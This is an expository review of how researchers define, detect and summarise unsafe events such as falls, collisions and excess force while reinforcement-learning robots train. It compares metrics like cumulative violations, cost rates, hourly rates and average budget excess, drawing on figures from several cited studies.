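# Measuring and reporting safety during training in real-robot reinforcement learning

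## Why safety while learning needs its own measurement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Most researchers do this in simulators, where a fall damages nothing. Some train on a physical robot instead, often because no available simulator reproduces the friction, contact and wear that the task depends on. A robot that learns this way will usually behave badly before it behaves well, and it does so with real motors and gears, sometimes near people. An unsafe event is anything that a study counts against safety, such as a fall, a collision, excess force or a departure from the workspace. The number of unsafe events during learning is a different quantity from the robot's safety afterwards, so researchers have to measure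 it separately.

### Learning on a physical robot

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged, 1.2 kg robot to walk from scratch in about an hour. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses (24 numbers, mostly joint angles and speeds) into commands for its eight joints. The *reward* is the distance it has moved in the desired direction since the last step. *Exploration* means trying actions other than the one the policy currently rates best. The robot needs to explore because it can only discover a better gait by moving in ways it has not yet tried.

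An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which ends after a set number of steps or at a failure such as a fall. A *reset* returns the robot to a starting state. In a simulator this takes a line of code, but on hardware a person often has to put the robot back by hand, which is called a *manual reset*. Lupu and colleagues designed their task to avoid manual resets. The rewarded direction reverses when the robot strays outside a circle of 30 cm radius, so learning continues without episodes. People still had to step in when the legs caught in the cables. A *training run* is one complete learning process from a fresh start (researchers often call repeated runs "seeds"). The team did five 80-minute runs with each of two algorithms, SARSA(λ) and soft actor-critic.

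The robot was damaged during training. A leg broke in one run, and the team repaired it within ten minutes and resumed. One caption in the paper places the break under SARSA(λ), another under soft actor-critic. Holes also appeared in the feet. For soft actor-critic, the team shortened the initial period of random actions from 5000 steps to 2000 (about four minutes), partly because random actions could damage the robot. Their performance measure, average reward, does not capture any of this, although they did mark interruptions on the learning curves.

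### Cost and the constrained problem

Cost is the number a learning system receives for unsafe behaviour, and it is separate from reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for this separation in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). If a designer instead subtracts a penalty from the reward for each fall, the robot learns to accept falls when the penalty is too small and may learn nothing when it is too large. The designer cannot check beforehand which penalty will give the safety they want. With a separate cost, they can state directly how much is tolerable.

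The usual way to write this down is the *constrained Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right]\le d$$

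Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\tau\sim\pi$ is an episode it produces. The steps of the episode are numbered from $t=0$ to $T$, and at each step the system receives a reward $r_t$ and a cost $c_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, which vary because the robot's actions and their results are both partly random. The task is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost per episode stays within $d$, the cost budget that a study allows.

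The budget applies to an average, so a policy can comply with it and still exceed it in individual episodes. Suppose an episode lasts 1000 steps and each step above a speed limit counts as 1 towards the budget. A budget of 25 then lets the robot speed for 2.5 per cent of the time on average. A policy that speeds for 25 steps in every episode meets this budget, and so does one that speeds for 50 steps in half its episodes and never in the other half. Each step above the speed limit is a constraint violation, meaning an unsafe event defined by a stated limit on a measured quantity. Authors also use "violation" for exceeding the budget $d$, which is a different event.

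The more serious gap is that the constraint applies to a policy, but a training run passes through a long series of policies. The final policy can satisfy it even if earlier ones did not. Ray and colleagues conceded that the framework defines which policies are acceptable but does not by itself provide a way to evaluate exploration.

### Two questions, two answers

Researchers can therefore ask how safe the final policy is, meaning the controller they evaluate after training ends, and how much harm occurred during training. The two answers can be very different. In an invented example, two methods each train the same legged robot for 500 episodes, and the researchers then test each final policy for 100 more.

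| Episodes | Falls, method A | Falls, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 12 | 85 |
| 101–200 | 6 | 60 |
| 201–300 | 3 | 30 |
| 301–400 | 1 | 4 |
| 401–500 | 1 | 1 |
| All of training | 23 | 180 |
| Test of the final policy | 1 | 1 |

A reader who saw only the last row would think the two methods were equal. If each fall takes three minutes to inspect and fix, method A needs a little over an hour of human work and method B needs nine hours.

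Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) report a similar case in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, where they trained simulated cars to overtake on a two-lane highway. In 2000 test episodes, their own method, COX-Q, had 99 collisions and a rival, TQC-ORAC, had 97. During training, however, COX-Q had 1665 unsafe events (collisions and departures from the road) and TQC-ORAC had 3215. The comparison is limited because each method had only one training run. TQC-ORAC's final policy also ran out of time in 887 of the test episodes, while COX-Q's never did, so the final policies were similar in collisions but not in overall performance. The training counts exclude the first 5120 of 512,000 steps, which is a small share but covers the period when a policy has learned least.

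A method that is safer than another in testing can be less safe during training. At a simulated intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 12 test collisions compared with 23 for CAL, but it had 1123 unsafe events during training compared with CAL's 739.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found a similar split on a simulated benchmark with ten runs per method. In one task, a humanoid has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods whose training they examined finished within the cost budget, but three had exceeded it during training, one by more than the entire budget on average. The fourth barely learned the task, which may well be why it never exceeded the budget. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' simulated humanoid task, none of the rival methods got the humanoid walking fast enough to reach the speed limit, and their costs stayed near zero in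 both training and testing. A low count of unsafe events is therefore hard to interpret unless the reward is reported with it.

### The policy that moves the robot

The *behaviour policy* is whatever controls the robot during training, including exploration noise, software filters and human takeovers. It often differs from the policy that researchers evaluate. In the first four minutes of a soft actor-critic run on the Open Ant, random numbers drove the legs, not the learned policy. Under SARSA(λ), the robot was set to pick about a quarter of its actions at random. An evaluation with this randomness switched off would test a controller that had never moved the robot in training.

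The size of the difference depends partly on the algorithm. An *on-policy* method, such as SARSA(λ), learns from experience that its current policy has just produced, so the policy it learns is also the one that acts. An *off-policy* method, such as soft actor-critic, stores past experience and can learn from actions that another policy chose. This makes better use of scarce data and permits bolder exploration.

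COX-Q is an off-policy method built around that difference. The target policy is the product of training, and an exploration policy derived from it collects the data. At each step, COX-Q shifts the target policy's average action in the direction that increases an optimistic estimate of future reward. If the estimated cost is already over the budget, it changes that direction so that the shift should not raise the cost further. It also shortens the shift if a full one would push the expected cost past the budget, and it adjusts the largest permitted shift according to the costs in recent experience. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control does not work well early in training, because it relies on cost estimates that are still poor.

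They accordingly plot two cost curves, one for the episodes that gather training data and one for separate test episodes. On simulated robots with speed limits, COX-Q's test cost dropped quickly to almost zero while its training cost ran roughly level near the budget. From the test curve alone, a reader would conclude that the robots had stopped speeding early on, when in fact they kept speeding at about the permitted rate. (What that rate was is unclear, since the main text gives the budget as 5 per episode and the appendix gives 25.)

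The two curves coincide for the on-policy methods in the same comparison, but only when exploration noise stays on during testing. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) trained five on-policy methods in simulation with random noise on their actions and evaluated them without it. The noise shrank towards zero over training, so the mismatch would have been largest early on, when one also expects the most safety problems.

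Safety during training can also differ from the safety of the learned policy when a filter is used. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes a filter with which a learning system committed no violations in two simulated tasks, across five runs each. This result applies to the learner and the filter together, and the learned policy might break the limits as soon as someone removed the filter. Without a filter, standard soft actor-critic committed violations early in training, then fewer as its policy became safer, so the running total levelled off.

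A safety measure with "training" in its name can still be based on a policy other than the one that collected the training data. Tomilin and colleagues compute their measure of violations during training from the evaluated cost of the policy at successive points in the run. This describes how the policy developed, but whether it also describes what happened to the robot depends on how closely evaluation matched data collection.

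### How the question entered the field

Before 2019, researchers who cared about safety during training either checked cost curves for spikes or counted how often the system entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI endorsed counting. They also released Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs, and asked for three measures: the final policy's reward, its compliance with the cost limit, and the cost rate, which is the average cost over all of training. They wanted the measure of safety during training to cover all of the system's actual experience, and they warned against relying on separate test behaviour. But they still ranked every method that met the cost limit above every method that didn't, and used the cost rate only to help rank the methods that met it.

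In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argued that a real system has no separate training environment, so every exploratory action has real consequences. They proposed that researchers count violations of each constraint, both during training and once the system is in use. They also distinguished methods that aim for safety during training from methods that violate constraints during training but produce a policy that satisfies them. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) built these ideas into a set of simulated tasks. They tracked violations of each constraint throughout training and generally evaluated the same policy they were training. Their plots, however, show violations after learning had settled and within a single episode, not how they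 accumulated over training.

Gronauer, by contrast, deliberately measured safety only at convergence, when learning has settled, because many researchers train in a simulator and move only the finished policy to a robot. The choice is sound for that use, since a simulated fall breaks nothing, but it is of little help to anyone who plans to continue training on the robot itself. Gronauer reports that policies in the benchmark's running tasks could exceed the cost limit after a few updates, and a score taken at the end omits those violations.

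Papers still differ in how they report safety during training. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) defined one cost rate for testing and another for the whole training process. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) concluded that benchmark metrics still either ignored safety during training or gave only a general impression of it. *CRAX* focuses its main results on the final policy and puts the results on training in an appendix.

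### What a training-safety figure is for

Measuring safety during training is most obviously useful for choosing a method, particularly one with a safety device whose effect is hard to predict. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulation study, examines recovery policies, separate controllers that take over when the learning policy gets close to danger. Training with a recovery policy below a certain level of competence led to roughly three times as many falls as a standard algorithm without one, and earned almost no reward. A team that assumed a recovery policy could do no harm could discover the error by counting falls during training.

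To plan supervision, a laboratory needs to know how often per hour somebody will have to attend to the robot, since that decides whether one person can watch several machines. Interventions need to be counted separately from unsafe events, because many of them follow from nothing unsafe. On the Open Ant, soft actor-critic led to more cable tangles than SARSA(λ), but Lupu and colleagues point out that the robot also moved more with soft actor-critic. A fair comparison therefore needs both the number of events and the exposure, which is the amount of robot operation over which they occurred, in hours, steps or episodes.

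A count of unsafe events is only a partial guide to wear. Falls and collisions load the joints, so fewer of them should mean fewer broken parts. But repeated impacts during ordinary walking, which no study would list as unsafe, made holes in the Open Ant's feet. Someone budgeting for spare parts would also want the operating hours and a repair log.

A reviewer can tell what "safe learning" means in a paper from the safety numbers it reports. If they come only from tests of the final policy, the claim covers that policy and not the training that produced it. If they come from training, it matters whose actions they count, from which step onwards, whether the robot was learning the task at all, and where the events took place. *SafeExplorer* states that the falls it reduces are simulated and that showing the same reduction on hardware is future work.

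## Defining and detecting unsafe events

Two laboratories can record different numbers of falls for the same robot run if one counts each time the body hits the floor and the other counts each time it tilts past some angle. The team running the robot therefore needs a definition exact enough that a program, or an outsider reviewing the recordings, would get the same count.

### Writing the definition before training

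The team should start from the harm it wants to avoid, such as a stripped gear or a cracked connector, and pick a measurable quantity that changes when that harm is close. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them, so the team may need to ask whoever repairs the robot. The threshold can come from a manufacturer's rating, or from recordings of normal operation plus a margin. The definition should also name the sensor, its sampling rate and any filtering, because smoothing a signal lowers its peaks. It needs rules for when an event starts and ends. Someone also has to check for unsafe events that the sensors miss.

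Here is how that might look for two invented robots.

| Item | Fall of a walking robot | Excess force at a gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Torso height and tilt | Contact force in any direction |
| Threshold | Below 0.15 m, or tilt above 60° | 40 N |
| Sensor | Overhead camera and orientation sensor | Force sensor at the wrist |
| Sampling | 100 Hz, no filter | 500 Hz, no filter |
| Start | First reading past either limit | First reading above 40 N |
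| End | 1 s of standing within both limits | 0.5 s with no reading above 40 N |
| Human check | Video review for legs caught in cables | Video review for knocks by the elbow |

Before training, the team can test the definition on short recordings. They record the robot moving normally and push it over a few times, then check that the program flags every push and nothing else. After this test, the definition should stay fixed. The team should also keep the raw signals, because nobody can count old events again without them.

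An older version of *SafeExplorer*'s training program counted 168 falls for one of the recovery policies during pretraining in simulation. The code repository no longer contains the rule that version used to define a fall.

### What counts as a fall

In the same simulation study, a Unitree Go1 (a four-legged robot with 12 joints) counts as fallen when its base is below 0.22 m or above 0.65 m, or when it tilts more than 60° to the side (roll) or forwards or backwards (pitch). The robot normally stands at 0.3 m, so the lower limit detects a collapse. Because of the upper limit, a leap that lifts the base above 0.65 m counts as a fall even if the robot would have landed on its feet. An episode that runs out of time never counts as a fall, even if the robot is halfway over at that moment.

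The study's results for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, depend even more on the definition. In the standard version no posture ends the episode, so counting early endings as falls always gives zero. *SafeExplorer* adds a rule that ends the episode when the torso is more than 0.5 m from its normal height or pitches past about 90°. Without that rule, every method in the main comparison would have recorded zero falls. The rule is reasonable, but the resulting counts can't be compared with results from the standard version.

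The researchers also changed the height limits for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, from 0.2–1.0 m to 0.3–1.5 m. Lupu and colleagues list the standard Ant's torso as 0.5 m across, so a torso lying on the floor has its centre at 0.25 m. If the modified Ant has the same torso, a robot in that position counts as fallen under the new limits but healthy under the standard ones.

A constraint violation can happen well before a fall. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a real four-legged robot, the 7 kg Minitaur, with a limit on how far its torso should tilt. They define a safety margin at each step:

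$$f_s=\min\left(\hat p-|p|,\ \hat r-|r|\right)$$

Here $p$ and $r$ are the pitch and roll that an orientation sensor measures, and the limits are $\hat p = 15°$ and $\hat r = 30°$. The margin is positive while the robot is inside both limits and negative once it crosses either. The limits are meant to prevent falls, which can easily damage the Minitaur's motors. A robot that topples will cross them, but a robot can also cross them and recover.

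A count of tilt violations is therefore an imperfect count of close calls. On a soft mattress, the Minitaur learned gaits that tilted the torso more to lift the feet higher, so tilt violations could increase as the robot gets better at walking. A robot can also fall without violating the constraint if its legs fold under it and its torso stays level. A study that counts tilt violations should also count falls, under a separate name.

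### Force, keep-out regions and dropped objects

Researchers define unsafe events for a robot arm bolted to a table by what the arm touches and what happens to the objects it handles, since it can't fall. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot. They counted excessive contact force and entry into a keep-out region around parts of the motherboard as unsafe events. They don't state how much force was excessive, so another laboratory could not reproduce the count.

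In two simulated tasks, Shithil and Liu also counted dropped objects, objects that left the workspace, and jamming, which happens when a badly aligned nut sticks on its peg. Jamming is harder to recognise than a drop, and their criterion of "large" misalignment gives no threshold. A usable definition would specify an angle of misalignment, or a length of time without progress while the arm is still pushing.

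Some of these events are also task failures. In one simulated task, the robot has to pull the middle block out of a stack, and dropping the block counts as both a task failure and a safety violation. Any method that improves at this task will have fewer unsafe events, so the safety count adds less information than it appears to. Excessive force is different, because a robot can insert a connector successfully and still press too hard.

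Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, studied insertion tasks, which require the arm to touch things. They defined a collision as a contact force above a maximum in any direction, though they don't give the maximum, and they ended the episode at each collision. They wanted a milder limit than the arm's built-in emergency stop, which triggers only at the robot's limits, interrupts the whole session and needs a person to restart it. Counting only emergency stops would miss the milder collisions.

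They then measured, in simulation, whether a penalty for safety violations makes training safer. Eight versions of the controller each trained for 50,000 steps per session, with and without a penalty of 10 points per violation. The versions differ in the type of force control (P or A) and in how many quantities the policy sets (the number). These are the average collisions per session for four of them:

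| Version | No penalty | Penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-14 | 206 | 121 | 41% |
| P-19 | 392 | 183 | 53% |
| A-13pd | 462 | 300 | 35% |
| A-18 | 457 | 451 | 1% |

All eight versions had fewer collisions with the penalty, though the difference for A-18 is negligible. The paper reports a 115 per cent change for P-19 because it divides the difference by the smaller count. Even without the penalty, the reward was lower when contact forces were high, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a second penalty to an existing one.

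Ending an episode at a collision also affects the collision count. Each episode can contain at most one collision, but a robot that collides early starts the next episode sooner and can collide again. Two sessions of 50,000 steps can therefore contain very different numbers of episodes, and the reduction in collisions per episode may differ from the reduction per step.

Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained P-14 and A-13pd on a real arm, twice on each of two tasks and always with the penalty. In fitting a metal ring onto a bolt, P-14 averaged 45 collisions per session and A-13pd averaged 34. In fitting a peg into a pulley, they averaged 26 and 4. The researchers attribute the lower numbers to the pulley, which was slightly flexible and softened the contact. A force-based count therefore depends on the stiffness of the workpiece as well as on the learning method. P-14 had far fewer collisions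 than A-13pd in simulation, but more on hardware in both tasks. The tasks were different and two sessions are very few, but I would not be confident that a ranking from simulation holds on a real arm.

### One stretch of behaviour, several counts

Even with a fixed threshold, the count depends on how a program groups its detections. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, introduced faults into a simulated arm that moves blocks and recorded the safety violations that followed. The arm does no reinforcement learning, but the same counting problem arises in training. The safety monitor runs at 240 Hz and detects contact forces above 3000 N and blocks outside a box-shaped workspace. It ignores the arm's contact with the table base and normal forces on an object in the gripper. Joy chose 3000 N because ordinary grasps in this simulator produced 2000 to 2600 N. A force of 3000 N is roughly the weight of 300 kg,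 so this threshold should not be used on a real arm.

At 240 Hz, a contact that lasts half a second produces 120 detections, so the monitor merges them into one incident. An incident starts at the first step with a violation and ends after 15 consecutive steps (about 0.06 s) without one. This gap is the *merging window*.

In one condition, a fault sent the arm towards targets beyond its reach. The violations that followed can be counted as 124 raw detections, 2 distinct incidents, or 602 time steps (2.5 seconds). The number of incidents matters to someone who has to inspect the robot after each one, and the duration matters to someone worried about sustained load on a motor. The number of raw detections is the least useful because it depends on how often the monitor writes to its log. Here the monitor seems to have logged only about one unsafe step in five, and the paper does not explain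 why.

Joy recounted the incidents with windows from 1 to 60 steps to test whether the choice of window mattered. The number of incidents never changed, because each violation continued without a break for hundreds of steps. We can infer little from this about intermittent contact, where the window does matter. For example, a gripper rattling against a fixture might make four contacts of 5 steps each, with 20 clear steps between them. A 15-step window would count these as four incidents, and a 30-step window would count them as one. Authors should state the window in seconds, since 15 steps is 0.06 s at 240 Hz but 1.5 s at the 10 Hz of the USB robot.

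Shithil and Liu count a continuous failure as one event, and a new event requires a reset followed by a new failure. This works well for a dropped connector, which stays dropped, but less well for excessive force. An arm that strikes the board, withdraws and strikes it again before a reset appears to have one event under this rule. They also keep event counts separate from the labels that train their safety software, which treat every step after the first failure as unsafe. A failure early in a 120-step episode can therefore produce more than a hundred unsafe labels but only one event.

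### Grading severity

During training on the USB task, Shithil and Liu counted an average of 15 unsafe events per three-hour session with their own method and 56 with a learner that had no safety filter. These totals combine excess force with entries into keep-out zones, so a reader can't tell whether the 15 events were hard impacts or brief entries.

The separate counts per constraint that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed would help here. Suppose method A has 2 force violations and 18 workspace departures, while method B has 12 and 3. Method B has the lower total, 15 against 20, but most laboratories would prefer method A because method B exceeded the force limit six times as often.

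Separate counts still don't distinguish a light blow from a heavy one, so it helps to measure how bad each event was. *SafeFall* (2025) measures the highest joint torque, joint reaction force and contact force in each fall of a simulated humanoid robot. Over more than 5000 falling scenarios, a controller trained to fall well reduced these peaks by 78, 67 and 68 per cent compared with the robot's normal controller. A count of falls could not have detected this improvement, because the robot was falling in every scenario. However, a high peak does not prove damage, because motors can often withstand a brief torque of three to five times their continuous rating.

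Different measures can also rank the same controllers differently. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several controllers for a falling humanoid. The trained policy had the lowest contact force and motion energy, but it used its joints actively to resist the fall. A controller that held a default pose therefore had the lowest actuation impulse, a measure of how hard the motors work. Which controller is gentler on the robot depends on whether the shell or the motors are more likely to break. A team should choose its severity measure before training, based on the weakest part of its robot.

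Force peaks, like other detections, need to be merged carefully. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a humanoid that went limp produced several force peaks as it hit the ground, some above 400 N. A program with a force threshold and a short merging window could count this fall as several events. If the robot has no force sensor at the point of impact, a camera can at least measure the impact speed. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a fall at 2 m/s carries four times the energy of one at 1 m/s.

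On hardware, repairs and downtime are often the most practical measures. Ha and colleagues report that each reset of the Minitaur took more than 12 seconds, which was longer than a whole episode. The Open Ant's broken leg caused up to ten minutes of downtime, about as much as fifty such resets. Such records are rare in this literature. Neither Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues nor Shithil and Liu report any damage or repairs, so readers can't tell whether the 45 collisions per session in the ring task did any harm.

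Gradual wear is harder to grade because it doesn't happen at a single moment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that physical systems usually have no direct measurement of wear on their motors and joints. The Open Ant can report motor load and temperature, which would at least show how much each training run strained the motors.

### How detection fails

Every sensor has blind spots. The force sensor in the insertion study sits at the end of the arm, so it would not register an elbow hitting the table. A torso sensor cannot detect a leg caught in a cable. Some blind spots are deliberate. The monitor in *Alpha* ignores grasping forces to avoid false alarms, so it cannot detect a gripper crushing what it holds.

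Safety checks can also miss short events. In the insertion study, the force controller runs at 500 Hz and the policy at 20 Hz. The published algorithm checks the force limit once per step. If that means once per policy decision, the checks are 50 milliseconds apart, and a 10-millisecond impact would usually go unrecorded. A smoothing filter also lowers brief peaks in the force signal.

People have to fill these gaps, and they make errors too. For the USB task, a person watched each recorded attempt and marked the first moment of failure. Shithil and Liu don't mention whether that person knew which method had produced the recording. Someone who expects the new method to be safer may not count a borderline contact as a failure, and with only 15 events in a session, a few such decisions would matter. Guarding against this takes little work. A colleague can remove the method's name from the files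 and shuffle them, and a second person can label a sample to see how often the two labelers agree.

The program may also end the episode before the event is over. In *SafeExplorer*, the simulated Go1's episode ends as soon as the robot tilts past 60°, which may be before its body hits the floor, so there may be no impact to measure. A real robot keeps falling after the program stops, so the recording should continue until the robot is still. Ha and colleagues ended episodes when the Minitaur was close to the edge of its training area and moving towards it. This precaution is sensible, but it turns some departures from the workspace into early stops, so a team that does the same should count those stops separately.

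The last failure is to choose the threshold after seeing the results. Suppose method A exceeds 40 N ten times and 50 N six times, while method B exceeds 40 N twelve times and 50 N three times. A researcher who tries both limits can make either method look safer. Recording a dated definition before seeing the results prevents this, and reporting counts at neighbouring thresholds shows whether the ranking depends on the choice. Shithil and Liu did something similar for the thresholds at which their software takes over from the learning policy. They used 100 recorded attempts to set the thresholds before training, and later raised and lowered them by 20 per cent. The success rate changed by less than 9 per cent in every task. They don't report how much the number of unsafe events changed, which is more important for a safety method.

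## Choosing a measure that summarises a training run

Once a team has defined what counts as an unsafe event, each training run produces a long list of these events and their times. Most papers reduce this list to one or two numbers. Researchers use at least seven formulas to do this, and the choice of formula can change which of two methods looks safer.

### Totals and cost rates

The simplest measure is the total number of unsafe events, often called cumulative violations:

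$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in the training run, and $v_t$ is 1 if a new unsafe event begins at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A laboratory needs this total to estimate its repair bill. Comparing methods by this total is fair only if they had the same exposure, because a team can lower its total by stopping earlier.

In *SafeExplorer*'s simulated Ant task, every method trained for 8 million steps, so the total numbers of falls are comparable. The robot fell 37,600 times on average under proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism. It fell 866 times under the study's own method, which uses a recovery policy, and 838 times under constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains a single policy with a limit on safety violations. CPO had about as few falls as the study's method but less than half the reward (1153 against 2698).

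The *cost rate* divides the total cost by the number of steps:

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

If each unsafe step costs 1, the cost rate is the fraction of training steps that the robot spent in an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues preferred it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths. It is also easy to check against a cost budget, because multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode. To average over several tasks, they divided each cost rate by the rate for unconstrained PPO on the same task.

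They called their choice "potentially controversial" and conceded two flaws. First, averaging over a long run can hide early harm. Suppose a robot has 2000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.02 if training stops at that point and 0.002 if it continues to a million steps, although the harm is the same. Second, a run whose cost swings between very high and very low can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

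The cost rate counts unsafe steps, not events, so it is also the same for a robot that leans on a fixture for 200 steps and one that strikes the fixture 200 times for one step each.

### Which hours to count

People who run robots usually think in hours, and a step can last 0.01 seconds on one robot and 0.1 on another. The hourly rate is

$$\lambda=\frac{N}{H}$$

where $H$ is the number of hours of exposure. The formula is trivial, but the result depends heavily on which hours go into $H$.

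In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two simulated humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk forwards at 0.5 m/s. To keep the amount of data realistic for a physical robot, they limited each run to one simulated robot and 250,000 steps, or 83 minutes at 50 steps per second. They counted a robot as having learned to walk once its episodes averaged at least 500 of a possible 600 steps and its speed averaged at least 0.4 m/s in three consecutive windows of 1000 steps. With their full method, the G1 learned to walk after about 13 minutes and fell 443 times, averaged over two runs.

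Over the whole 83 minutes, this averages about 320 falls an hour. But across all the runs in which a robot learned to walk, 99 per cent of the falls happened before it could walk. If that share holds for the G1, it fell about 439 times in the first 13 minutes, or some 2000 times an hour, and about four times in the remaining 70 minutes. The average describes neither period, and it would drop to about 160 if the team doubled the length of training, because the robot would spend the extra time walking.

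The same calculation for other versions of the method shows that a rate can mislead even when it covers only the dangerous period. One version leaves out *symmetry augmentation*, which gives the learner mirror-image copies of the robot's experience. Another makes the joints follow their commands less stiffly.

| Robot and version | Falls | Minutes until walking | Falls per hour, whole run | Falls per hour before walking |
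|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, full method | 443 | 13 | 320 | 2020 |
| G1, no symmetry augmentation | 646 | 21 | 470 | 1830 |
| T1, full method | 437 | 13 | 310 | 2000 |
| T1, less stiff joints | 2567 | 66 | 1850 | 2310 |

Without symmetry augmentation, the G1 fell 46 per cent more times in total but fewer times per hour before it could walk. Comparing only the hourly rates would therefore favour the worse version. The full method reduces falls mostly because the robot learns to walk sooner, and to a much smaller extent because it falls less often while learning. Bohlinger and Peters likewise conclude that learning faster also means falling less.

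Readers cannot calculate the fall rate before walking from the published averages for the weakest version, which had less stiff joints and no symmetry augmentation. On the G1, the number of falls is averaged over all seven runs, but the time until walking is averaged over only the four in which the robot learned to walk. Dividing one by the other would mix two different groups of runs.

A simulator resets instantly, so none of these hours includes time spent picking the robot up. On hardware, that time can easily exceed the time spent moving. If each reset took one minute, 443 falls would add 7.4 hours to the 83 minutes of operation, and the rate would drop from 320 falls an hour to about 50. With three-minute resets, it would be about 19. The robot falls equally often per hour of operation in each case, so counting reset time makes a laboratory with slower resets appear to have a safer robot.

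Including reset time in the fall rate also hides differences between methods. With one-minute resets, no robot can fall more than 60 times an hour. Before it could walk, the G1 would fall about 58 times an hour both with and without symmetry augmentation. Counting time for battery charging, repairs and lunch breaks has a similar effect. To compare methods, a team should divide falls by the time the robot spent operating. Total laboratory time is also worth reporting, under its own label, because it is the right denominator for planning staff.

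### When good episodes cancel bad ones

Ray and colleagues' second flaw, the swinging cost, is easiest to see with a few numbers. Suppose a team evaluates the policy at four equally spaced checkpoints during training, and the cost budget is 25 per episode. These are the results of four invented runs:

| Run | Cost at each checkpoint | Mean cost | Average excess, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
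| A | 75, 25, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| B | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0 |
| C | 50, 0, 50, 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Runs A and B have the same mean cost, which equals the budget. But the policy in run A started with a cost of three times the budget, which the two zeros at the end offset in the mean. The policy in run B never exceeded the budget.

The last column is the measure that Tomilin and colleagues use in *CRAX*. If $\hat C(t)$ is the evaluated cost per episode after $t$ steps, $d$ is the budget, and training lasts from $T_0$ to $T_1$, it is

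$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

The $\max$ replaces every negative difference with zero, so a cheap period cannot offset an expensive one. In run A, the excesses are 50, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 12.5, which is half the budget, so the result is 0.5. (The name in the paper is "cumulative violation", but the measure is an average and has nothing to do with the total $N$ above.)

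On the simulated *CRAX* tasks, this measure showed a difference between two methods, PPOLag and PPOPID, whose final results were similar. Both are *Lagrangian* methods, which penalise cost and adjust the size of the penalty during training, but PPOPID adjusts it in a way meant to prevent overshooting. PPOPID had a lower average excess on every task where either method exceeded the budget.

A score of zero is harder to interpret. On two of the eight tasks, every constrained method whose training the researchers examined scored zero, but even PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the budget, so the limit was too generous to test the methods. Runs B and D also both score zero, although run B has a steady cost and run D has none. Ray and colleagues argued against measures of excess for this reason, since equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk whether or not they are within the budget.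 The objection is strong when each unit of cost is a fall, because a fall within the budget can still break a leg. It is weaker when the budget marks a level that is harmless, such as a few seconds slightly above a cautious speed limit.

The average excess also doesn't show when a run exceeded its budget. Runs A and C both score 0.5, but run A had stabilised by the end, while run C was still alternating between twice the budget and zero.

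Theorists have worked on the cancellation problem for several years, because it affects what a proof of safe learning actually guarantees. They usually measure *regret*, a running total of how far a learner falls short of some standard. For a cost budget there are two versions:

$$R_{\text{signed}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d)\qquad\qquad R_{+}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(C_k-d,\ 0)$$

Here $C_k$ is the expected cost of the policy that acts in episode $k$, and $K$ is the number of episodes. If the costs in run C kept alternating forever, the signed regret would never exceed 25, while the positive-part regret would grow by 25 every two episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls this effect "error cancellations". A low positive-part regret guarantees a low signed regret, but the reverse does not hold, as *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC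 Guarantees* (2024) points out. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) adds that an algorithm with zero signed regret may keep violating the constraint in some episodes and making up for it in others.

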